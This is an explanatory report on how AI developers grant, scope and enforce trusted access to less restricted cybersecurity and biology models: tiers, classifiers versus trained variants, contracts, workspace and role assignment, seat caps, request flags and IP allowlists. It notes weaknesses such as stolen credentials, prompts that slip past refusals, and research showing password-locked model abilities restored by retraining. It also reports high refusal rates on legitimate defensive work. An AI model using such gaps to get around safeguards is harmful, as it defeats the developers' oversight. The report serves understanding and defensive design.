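# How trusted access to less restricted AI models is limited, expires and is revoked

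## What an exemption is and who gives one

Developers of large AI models train and configure them to refuse some requests in fields where the same knowledge can protect or harm people, mainly cybersecurity and biology. An exemption is permission for a vetted user to get model help that these default safeguards would block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, both grant exemptions through programmes usually called "trusted access" or "verification".

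A security engineer at a hospital might read that a program on its servers may have a flaw. Before taking the servers offline, she wants to know whether the flaw is real and whether an intruder could use it, so she asks a model for a short piece of code that triggers it. Security workers call this validating the flaw. An extortionist who wants to break into the same hospital needs the same code and can ask for it in the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone about to patch a system or attack it.

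A developer who judges only the text must treat the two alike. If the model answers, the extortionist gets his code. If it refuses, the engineer loses time or has to patch without the code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. This is why developers are interested in who is asking. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access, as well as on the model.

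An identity check alone is weak protection because it confirms who the engineer is but gives the developer little information about what she will ask for next month or who may have stolen her password. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of its users or developer. The company therefore supplements identity checks with account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations.

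It is also somewhat awkward for a private company to choose who may have the better tools. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective criteria and automated checks instead. Yet in the same announcement it limited its most permissive cyber model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By late 2026 individuals could not apply for OpenAI's higher cyber tier. Access seems to depend more on the developer's own review when a model is more permissive.

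Defenders can use some of the blocked capabilities without an exemption. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) attributes the greatest risk to direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that runs the model in the background and returns only a suggested patch gives such a user much less opportunity to do so. This suits a firm that wants its own code scanned, but an exemption remains the practical route for a researcher whose work consists of asking the model unexpected questions.

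### Where the block sits

A classifier is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and can block them. A model-level refusal comes from the model itself, which has learned in training to decline certain requests. A developer can switch off the classifier for one customer, but the model's trained refusals remain. To reduce those refusals, the developer may need a model variant, which is a version trained or configured to refuse less in a given field.

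OpenAI published a test that separates the effects of the two layers, using requests for advanced security work such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards. It completed only 2.0% with the system-level safeguards removed, because the model itself kept refusing. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a variant of Sol trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber.

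OpenAI chose those requests for their difficulty, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday defensive work such as investigating an incident, where removing the outer layer is supposed to help. A model can also complete a request without answering it well. On another OpenAI test, which asked models to find flaws in a body of code and write them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI suspects that its shorter reports lowered its score. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far less often and is better at some specialist tasks, but a defender could reasonably keep using the general model for others.

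Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but only members of the access programmes can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the next pair in the same way. For several kinds of request, including penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), Fable's safeguards pass the work to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead of refusing it. Anthropic calls the equivalent switch in biology a "fallback" to a less capable model.

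The need for exemptions changes as these defaults change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, mostly benefiting people with health and classroom questions. Fable 5.1 then let all its users search for software vulnerabilities, while exploit development remained subject to the safeguards. A developer can thus reduce friction for users by making its general restrictions more precise, without vetting anybody.

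An exemption loosens only some safeguards. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which set out the first rules of its cyber programme, separated "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Approval lifted blocks only on the dual-use work. The current rules, in *Cyber Verification Program*, still bar extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and a cyber exemption does not change the biology safeguards. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still get refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows. OpenAI gives a similar warning about both of its cyber tiers.

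### The grant as a record

A grant is one exemption as issued. It is easiest to picture as a record with five fields, filled in here for the hospital.

| Field | What it records | The hospital's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The person or organisation with permission | The hospital's security team |
| Permitted work | The domain and the tasks within it | Validating flaws in the hospital's own systems |
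| Model | The models or variants that will help | One cyber variant |
| Place of use | The workspace, project or request where the exemption works | One workspace closed to other staff |
| End | The date, event or decision that closes the grant | Two weeks, or the patch if it comes sooner |

A grant can be limited by domain, task, model, person, workspace, request and time, and these limits together make up its scope. A tier is a level of access with its own permitted work, models and security requirements. Two organisations in the same tier can still hold grants of different scope, for example if one opens its workspace to five people and the other to fifty.

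Real grants don't set out these fields as neatly. Fintable, an Anthropic customer, posted the email that approved it on 2 September 2026, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). The email identifies the holder by an organisation number and describes the permitted work as dual-use cybersecurity, with examples including basic penetration testing and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The approval covers only that organisation, so a team that works through several must apply for each. The programme's rules determined which models the approval covered, at that time Opus and Sonnet models.

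Expiry is the automatic end of a grant or credential at a set time. Revocation is a decision to end a grant before it would otherwise end. A developer may also re-vet a holder, which means checking again, on a schedule or after a change, that the holder still qualifies.

The hospital's grant in the table is a task-bound grant, which is issued for one stated piece of work and closes when the work or its time window ends. A standing grant stays open until someone ends it, whatever the team is working on. Anthropic's cyber programme leans towards standing grants, approving a line of work more than a particular job. Applicants describe what their team does and how it will use Claude, and an administrator can later add people, within the tier's limits, without applying again.

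### Who approves and who switches it on

The developer decides whether an organisation qualifies, but in most business products the exemption takes effect only when the customer's administrator turns it on. After OpenAI approves an organisation, reduced refusals stay off until an owner enables them for chosen users or projects. Anthropic asks administrators of its Enterprise and developer accounts to assign the exemption to a role or a workspace. On its Team plan, the exemption switches on automatically for every user, so the administrator cannot limit it to some of them.

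A government also takes part when the access is most sensitive. Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for its highest cyber tier, and also worked with it to develop its programme for life scientists.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers, Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and Specialized Access is for the few that test critical systems such as power grids. A grant covers security work on the holder's own systems, and serving customers requires separate approval. Members must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations have an exception for zero data retention, which means Anthropic does not store their prompts and answers. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists what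 the company weighs: the nature of the work, whether it can verify the applicant, the risk that someone could divert or compel access, and whom the work ultimately serves. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products, includes an access programme formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Under Daybreak Blue, certain general-purpose models refuse fewer requests for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity and is open only to organisations, which need further approval to use the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI restricts both tiers to internal use on systems that the holder owns or has explicit permission to test. A commercial contract does not guarantee admission.

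In biology, OpenAI runs separate programmes for its general and specialised models. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations may use the general models for the research described in their approved applications, and must report material changes to what they told OpenAI. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* divides the specialised family, GPT-Rosalind, into a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for frontier biology. Approval for Discovery does not carry over to Research. Laboratories at US universities apply through a separate route, and a laboratory is not covered by a colleague's approval just because it has a university email address.

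Developers' own staff may also use less restricted models. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations of Mythos 5.1 with the cybersecurity safeguards off.

### From special access to tiers

The earliest of these programmes, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was in biology. It served select institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI and applied through their account representative. Its models could give more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocked anything associated with weaponisation. OpenAI gives no launch date, but it links the programme to its "Agent System Card", the July 2025 safety report on ChatGPT agent.

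Cybersecurity followed on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The pilot kept an invitation-only route for researchers who needed still more permissive models. On 14 April OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant less likely to refuse legitimate security work.

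Two programmes opened on 16 April. OpenAI offered its new biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, to qualified enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Anthropic announced the first Cyber Verification Program together with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's announcement dates the launch to a week after Project Glasswing's, and the exact day comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with coding, visual reasoning improvements* (2026).

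Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic separately gave organisations that secure the most important software access to its stronger Mythos models. The project began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For half a year, Anthropic ran this selective programme for its strongest model alongside an open application for the weaker ones, in which everyone accepted got the same level of access.

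OpenAI introduced tiers before Anthropic did. Its Daybreak programme dates from May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), and OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers on 6 October, all of which include Mythos models. Members of Glasswing and of the older cyber programme did not have to apply again. Anthropic assigned Glasswing members to Specialized Access for the new models and let existing access to older models continue on its old terms, so one organisation could hold permissions under two sets of rules.

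## Limits by domain, task and model

Anthropic divides its three cyber tiers by how closely the work resembles an attack. Defense Access covers a security team's daily operations: responding to incidents, analysing malware, writing rules to detect intruders, and sorting and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access lets members run penetration tests, copy a known attacker's methods, and build offensive tools and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access extends this work to critical infrastructure, such as flight operating systems and systems that transfer money between banks, and to research on the most severe techniques.

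Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. To get Specialized Access, even a company that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems and describe what it cannot do under Red Team Access. The tier therefore depends more on the task than on the importance of the organisation.

Similar tasks can require different levels of access. The hospital engineer who wants to validate a flaw appears to need only Defense Access, but she validates it with a short exploit, and exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. OpenAI divides the tasks differently. It lists vulnerability triage, secure code review, malware analysis, incident response and patch validation under Daybreak Blue, and advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research under Daybreak Red. In its August announcement, it also put exploit validation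 under Red. The engineer might therefore qualify for the help she needs in one company's lowest tier but have to apply for a higher tier at the other.

In all its tiers, Anthropic bars extortion, the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), damage in the physical world, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The ban on physical damage matters most under Specialized Access, where a tester may probe the controls of a power grid but may not break anything. An attacker can easily avoid the ban on stated intent by leaving the intent out. Cycode, a software security company that joined the earlier version of the programme, said approval also did not unlock mass data exfiltration, the bulk copying of data out of a victim's systems.

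A cyber grant leaves the biology safeguards in place, so biologists apply to a different programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic says this programme gives access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Separate programmes let Anthropic judge an applicant's competence in one field without trusting them in the other.

The Discovery tier of OpenAI's Rosalind biology models is for reviewing literature, analysing data, writing scientific code, interpreting laboratory protocols and planning experiments. OpenAI describes the Research tier only as supporting "frontier biological work", which leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. Discovery has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research, even though Research permits more sensitive work. Research organisations have passed an additional review, so OpenAI seems to be accepting closer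 monitoring as a partial substitute for closer vetting.

### Switching off a classifier or training a variant

A developer can loosen the screening around a model or train a variant that declines less often. An August 2026 test, which OpenAI calls Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, compared the two methods. Removing the screening under Daybreak Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. The screening classifier could still matter if an attacker found a wording that got past the model's trained refusals, because it would be the remaining barrier. A test made of plainly worded requests would not show that value.

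GPT-5.6-Cyber scored another 93 points above Sol with Blue. OpenAI trained it both to refuse less and to perform better on specialised cyber tasks, so some of the gain could come from skill, although the test mainly measures willingness. Models trained for cybersecurity can also differ in how permissive they are. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber left more than four in ten requests uncompleted, and security researchers had complained to OpenAI about its persistent refusals.

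OpenAI wrote the test itself to measure the benefit of a product it was launching, and did not publish the number of requests. The gap between 2% and 95% is too large for this to change the general conclusion, but the exact rates are less reliable. They also cannot be assumed to hold for Anthropic's models. Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, so Anthropic depends on the model itself complying with a request once the outer safeguards allow it. OpenAI's test does not measure how often Mythos would comply with similar requests.

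With a classifier, a developer can apply different settings to two customers who use the same model, and can restore the normal settings without retraining anything. A variant, by contrast, is another model to train, test, secure and eventually retire. OpenAI had to assess dangerous capabilities again for the GPT-5.6-Cyber variant before releasing it. It rated the variant "High" under its safety framework, the same as Sol and below "Critical".

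The variant's advantage in exploit work is also uneven. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits. ExploitBench is a harder test that targets V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, with more defences switched on and less information about the flaw. Sol with Blue did best on it when OpenAI limited the models to 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600.

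OpenAI's August announcement said that Blue "removes those guardrails", but OpenAI now describes it as giving general models "more precise safeguards". Blue may now narrow the filter rather than turn it off. If so, the August figure of 2.0% describes an older, looser version of the outer layer.

### Redrawing the line in biology

Anthropic's account of its 7 August 2026 biology update to Claude Fable 5 shows why a classifier blocks so much harmless work.

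Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It reasoned that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for users in every other field. The first classifier therefore had a wide safety margin, meaning that it also caught requests that were very likely harmless.

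To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

Professional biologists benefited much less than the 85% drop in fallbacks might suggest. Fable 5 still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate and harmful requests in these fields are hard to tell apart by their text. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a high blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood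 pressure crash. A chemist working on such a drug and a poisoner could both ask about those components.

A better classifier can remove mistakes at the edge of a domain, but requests at the centre are dual-use however accurate the classifier is. Vetting is most useful for these central requests. The safeguards may already have little effect on other work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks for AI agents, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The safeguards could still completely block one person's speciality even if the average difference across a benchmark is small.

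### What happens when a stronger model arrives

A grant that names a type of work but no fixed list of models can expand to new models without anyone changing the grant. Anthropic's cyber grants work this way. When Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October, it promised that each would include its most capable models and "new models moving forward". The tiers initially included Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2 to all of them.

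The permitted work stayed the same, but the model became more capable. Anthropic reports that scores rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and from 78.3% to 89.6% on another, CVE Rediscovery. An organisation that Anthropic had approved for penetration testing in October could now use a noticeably better assistant for the same work, and so could anyone who had stolen one of its accounts.

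Older members' access expanded more. When Anthropic moved them into the new tiers, a team that had described its work to get access to Opus and Sonnet models became eligible for Mythos 5.1 without a new application. Anthropic attached the new tiers' security requirements to the new models, so the team's precautions could increase with the model's ability. But Anthropic had judged the team trustworthy when misplaced trust would have done less harm.

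OpenAI ties its grants more closely to particular models. The table shows how OpenAI sets out the combinations.

| Models | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported general models; GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
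| GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, for existing holders only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception is people who have Blue in an organisation that also has approval for Red. Unlike other Blue users, they get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. OpenAI appears to rely on its closer review of the organisation, even though these users have only the lower tier.

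For everyone else, Blue loses some of its value as models improve. An independent researcher with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards or an older model with fewer refusals, but cannot use Astra with fewer refusals. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so the researcher has no ordinary way to get that combination. Anthropic's individual members, by contrast, get Mythos 5.2 under Defense Access.

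Even Red does not cover GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI approves organisations for it separately and verifies their security setup before the model will work. Similarly, approval for another Rosalind biology model does not by itself include GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which is open to a limited set of Research organisations. Those organisations can keep using GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research for work already under way.

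An alias can make a change of model hard to notice. OpenAI lets developers request its most advanced cyber models through the alias `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` instead of naming a specific version. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the version behind the alias. If OpenAI points the alias at a newer model, a customer's program could start using that model without any change on the customer's side. If the newer model required separate approval, OpenAI would have to check for it when the request arrives, because the alias does not identify the specific model.

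Approving each model separately lets the developer reconsider whether existing holders should have a new capability, but it also makes defenders wait, possibly while attackers use comparable models from elsewhere. Extending access to new models automatically avoids the wait and the repeated paperwork. OpenAI's treatment of the two cyber variants is a workable compromise, in which the whole tier can use one model and only the stronger one requires a further check. Anthropic could do something similar within its present tiers, since it adjusts each model's safeguards by tier and could keep them tighter on a model that proved unusually dangerous.

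### Limits in software and limits in contracts

Software can fully enforce limits on which models an organisation uses. For example, an organisation's requests to GPT-6 Cyber fail if it has no approval for that model. Limits on tasks are less reliable because they depend on a classifier or the model recognising the task. If a hospital's engineer asks about attacking a server, neither can verify that the hospital owns the server or that she has permission to attack it. Developers mostly rely on contracts to cover ownership and permission.

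Under the contract for Trusted Access for Cyber, the programme that became part of Daybreak, OpenAI permits "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", which it calls Approved Use Cases. Only the customer's own personnel may use the access. The contract forbids credential theft, evasion of defences and lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others on the same network. Professional testers do all these things, so the contract allows authorised testing, provided that it does not enable real harm or target live systems without permission. The same request can therefore be part of a legitimate test or a crime, depending on written permission that OpenAI may never see.

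The biology contract is narrower than the cyber contract because it limits a customer to the research in its approved application. OpenAI lists categories such as vaccine development, genomics, public health and biosafety. If a laboratory approved for vaccine work takes on a toxicology project, the model may well help, because the project is in the same domain and comes from the same account. But the laboratory would be outside its approved use, and failing to tell OpenAI about a material change would be a material breach. Cyber customers have the same duty to report changes, but their permitted purposes are general, so a security team can move between defensive projects more freely.

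OpenAI also requires government customers to use the access only for an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure, and it applies the same limit to the contractors who help them. A contractor may look for flaws in an agency's network but may not use the access to secure its own office network, even though the prompts could be identical if both networks run the same software.

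These clauses deter breaches mainly by making them expensive. A customer who breaks the cyber terms must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim, and the usual caps on the customer's liability do not apply. This deters a large company with assets and a reputation, but it does little to deter a thief using stolen credentials, who never agreed to the terms.

Anthropic has a comparable rule about whom the work serves. Independent bug bounty research counts as a member's own work, but a firm that works for clients needs a separate approval for each service or product. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review everything before it reaches the client, who never sees the raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but only at the Defense Access level and with data retention on. It does not yet accept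 products that let customers write their own prompts.

Anthropic relies on promises made in advance to ensure that targets are authorised. A company's in-house red team must confirm in its application that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. The requirement is sensible, but it doesn't let Anthropic see the permission for any particular test.

Customers can enforce part of such a promise with technical controls. OpenAI advises them to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce those limits with permission profiles in Codex, its coding agent. It also recommends running security work in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to sensitive systems or the open internet. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires controls on outbound network traffic, which can stop an agent from reaching a machine outside the test. Because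 the customer configures all of these controls, they offer little protection against a dishonest customer, though they work well against mistakes such as an agent straying outside the test or an employee mistyping an address.

A developer can limit the task more firmly by offering the model only through a product. Claude Security, which scans a company's code, ran on Mythos 5 from August 2026. A user chooses the code to scan and receives a list of findings, each with a type of weakness, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. Anthropic does not extend this access to Mythos to other products, so someone who wants to work on a fix interactively gets whichever models the organisation could already use. The software enforces the task limit almost entirely, but the hospital engineer could not ask the scanner for the code she needs to validate a flaw.

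### Building the limit into the model

The methods described so far leave the sensitive knowledge inside the model and control who can reach it. Some researchers have tried several designs that divide the model itself, so that a customer without a grant uses a model that lacks the knowledge or cannot access it. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Evžen Wybitul argued that access to dual-use answers should depend on user verification. The proposal is conceptual and does not include a tested system.

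The simplest design is a password. In *SudoLM* (2024), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to use its restricted knowledge only when the prompt contained a secret key, so one model could serve users with and without access. However, the knowledge remains available to anyone who learns the key or can retrain the model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to restore a locked ability fully. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. If a model had separate keys for biology and cybersecurity, someone who retrained it to unlock one might therefore unlock the other as well.

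Another design keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about such threats. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A developer with an access programme would also have to train a second, unfiltered model for its vetted biologists, which would be very expensive at the scale of a commercial model.

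*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents Selective Gradient Masking, a method intended to avoid the second training run. Normally, each training example can change any of a model's parameters. This method reserves some parameters for one domain, and examples labelled as belonging to that domain can change only those parameters. After training, the developer can delete the reserved parameters, which removes most of the model's knowledge of that domain. In principle, the developer could give approved biologists the complete model and everyone else the reduced one.

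They tested this by removing biology from a model with about 250 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. When some training examples were mislabelled, which is hard to avoid in a large collection of text, the method removed biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering did. The removal was also fairly durable. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. However, results from such a small model may not hold for the far larger ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Biology in an encyclopedia is also a much broader target than the specialised knowledge that worries developers.

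Resistance to retraining matters most when outsiders can obtain the model's parameters. Customers of a hosted model normally cannot, so a classifier and a divided model would look much the same to them, except that a clever prompt might get past the classifier but could not recover knowledge the model never had. Dividing a model also works only where the restricted knowledge can be separated from the rest. Biology can plausibly be separated from cybersecurity, but an engineer who validates a security flaw and an extortionist who exploits it need the same knowledge, so deleting it would take it from both.

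## Limits by person, workspace and request

A developer that cannot separate restricted knowledge from the rest has to control who can reach it. Anthropic and OpenAI do this in steps. The developer approves an organisation, an administrator assigns the access to part of that organisation, and a named user works within that part. In OpenAI's Daybreak, the user or program must also turn on reduced safeguards for the request. If any step is missing, the user normally gets standard safeguards or an error message.

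### Approving an organisation

"Organisation" here means one account with the developer, and a company can have several. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account, which staff use for chat and coding, and its Claude Console account, which connects the company's own programs to the models through an API (application programming interface), as separate organisations. An owner or administrator has to apply for each one. If the hospital gets approval for its Claude account and then runs a script through the Console, the normal blocks still apply to the script. A customer who applied from the wrong account has to apply again or ask Anthropic's account team for help.

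OpenAI lets one cyber approval cover both the API and the products that staff sign in to, ChatGPT and Codex. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company applies by filling in a form, the verification firm Persona contacts the person named on it to check the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. OpenAI's confirmation should identify the approved users and models, and the workspace or project to use first. In biology, OpenAI approves the API and the sign-in products separately, so a laboratory with the Rosalind models in ChatGPT may not be able to call them from its own programs.

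Access granted to an individual covers one person's account and has no administrator, so the main check after approval is at login. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to register a physical security key, and does not accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager instead.

### Assigning the grant within the company

In Claude Console, the administrator assigns the grant to a workspace, a part of the account with its own members and credentials. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the administrator creates the workspace, adds the approved users, attaches the grant and sets it to active. The cyber programme does not allow the grant to be assigned to the default workspace. This stops an administrator from accidentally loosening the safeguards on the company's general traffic, and lets a company that uses Claude to serve customers keep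 those customers' requests in a workspace without the grant.

Anthropic also checks the workspace's security settings. Its two higher tiers require API keys to be turned off in the workspace. An API key is a password for programs, and anyone who copies it can use it. If a setting doesn't meet the requirements, the workspace stays inactive and the administrator sees what to fix.

In Claude Enterprise, an administrator instead attaches the grant to a custom role and assigns that role to a group of employees, such as the red team. The built-in roles, including Owner, do not carry the grant, so seniority alone doesn't give an administrator reduced safeguards. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* warns that when a company starts taking roles from its staff directory, the next full synchronisation can return people from a custom role to a built-in one. A legitimate tester could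 therefore lose access without anyone deciding to remove it.

OpenAI gives administrators two separate sets of controls. For ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI tells the workspace owner to turn Daybreak off in the workspace default and then on for a chosen role. For the API, an owner of the API organisation must enable it on a project, which is OpenAI's equivalent of a Console workspace. Owning the project is not enough, and the default project is not eligible. Programs must use a key from the enabled project, so a team that moves its work there has to replace its old keys.

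| Product | Where the administrator assigns the grant | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team | Nowhere, because it turns on automatically | Every user |
| Claude Enterprise | A custom role | Members of the groups with that role |
| Claude Console | A workspace other than the default | Members of that workspace, within any seat cap |
| ChatGPT and Codex | A role in the workspace | People with that role |
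| OpenAI API | A project other than the default | People and programs with access to that project |

Before OpenAI had project controls, its *Trusted Access for Cyber* told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work, and not to enable the access on an organisation that also served outside customers. A software company can now keep its existing account and isolate the security team in one project, although some customers may still need a dedicated organisation.

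OpenAI similarly advises Enterprise administrators to keep a Rosalind model off for ordinary members and turn it on for a role held by approved researchers. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is off by default during an initial two-week preview for administrators. Academic laboratories use different controls, which the lead researcher manages.

Customers who use Claude through a cloud company assign the grant to a linked cloud account. They can link up to ten Amazon accounts or Google projects when they apply, and add others after approval without a new application. This saves paperwork for companies that organise their work by cloud account, but it also lets them extend the grant to more accounts without a new review by Anthropic.

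### Seat caps

Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users under Red Team Access and 25 under Specialized Access. Defense Access has no default limit. In the Console, every administrator of the organisation counts toward the limit, even one who only handles invoices. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but administrators can add people to workspaces, so counting only the current testers would probably understate how many people could gain access.

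If the organisation has more people in the programme than its cap allows, every workspace loses access under the programme until the number is back within the cap. Anthropic could instead have refused to admit the extra person and let everyone else keep working. Cutting off everyone gives administrators a strong reason to watch the number, but it also means a small clerical mistake can interrupt a team in the middle of a test.

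When a company fills empty seats in the two higher tiers, it may add only people who are on the team named in its application and meet the tier's security requirements. The seat cap does little to enforce this. A company with 12 testers and a cap of 75 has room for dozens of ineligible people, and the company's administrator is mainly responsible for keeping them out.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a Blue approval covers only the authorised person or service, and only for a particular workspace or project, model and product. A request from an authorised person using the approved model could therefore still fall outside the approval because it came from another project.

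### Switching it on for a request

Developers using OpenAI's Responses API choose safeguards with the `access_programs.cyber` field, which can be `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. OpenAI tells customers to use the Blue value for GPT-6 Sol, even if they also have Red access, and the Red value for the cyber models. Choosing Red does not select a model, so developers have to specify one separately.

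Leaving the field out is risky because the result can depend on the model. OpenAI warns, specifically about GPT-6.1 Terra, that requests without the field get standard safeguards. It says elsewhere that earlier models keep their existing behaviour in products that have no switch. Customers can make results predictable by setting the field every time, even when a request needs only standard safeguards. OpenAI's technical reference page *Cancel a response* lists a matching field in the returned record, which should help companies that log their requests.

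In the Codex app, the equivalent is a switch in the model menu, which is off by default. People who use Codex from the command line type `/daybreak`, while an unattended script can include the setting `-c daybreak=true`. Every run of that script then requests reduced safeguards, whatever the job. In the Agents API, the choice applies to a session. Control is therefore most precise when a person turns the setting on by hand.

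Anthropic's setup can limit access to a workspace or role, but no more narrowly. A penetration tester who wants the ordinary safeguards for unrelated work can use a different Console workspace, but has to remember to switch.

For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks where an API request comes from. By default, the customer must supply an allowlist of up to 50 internet addresses or address ranges. A request from any other address fails even with a valid key, according to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*. This helps prevent someone who copies a key from using it elsewhere.

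The address list is less useful against an intruder already inside the company, because OpenAI sees the address at which a request leaves the company's network, and a whole office may share one. The list also applies only to API requests, so it doesn't restrict where people sign in. To protect sign-in, OpenAI requires organisations with Red to enforce single sign-on, under which staff log in through their employer's identity system. If a project has its own active list, that list replaces the organisation's, even if the organisation's is stricter.

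Even a request that passes all these checks may not get an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an automated check that can delay a response. The response continues if the check finds it safe, and otherwise the product may withhold it.

### When a request fails

Some failures produce a clear error, while others are easy to mistake for a model that is simply unwilling to help.

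| What went wrong | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| The Claude request went to the default workspace | An error that the model was not found (404) |
| The user's Claude session or a program's temporary credential expired | An authorisation error (401) |
| The OpenAI request came from an address outside the allowlist | An authorisation error (401) with the code `ip_not_authorized` |
| The Daybreak switch in Codex was off | Standard safeguards |
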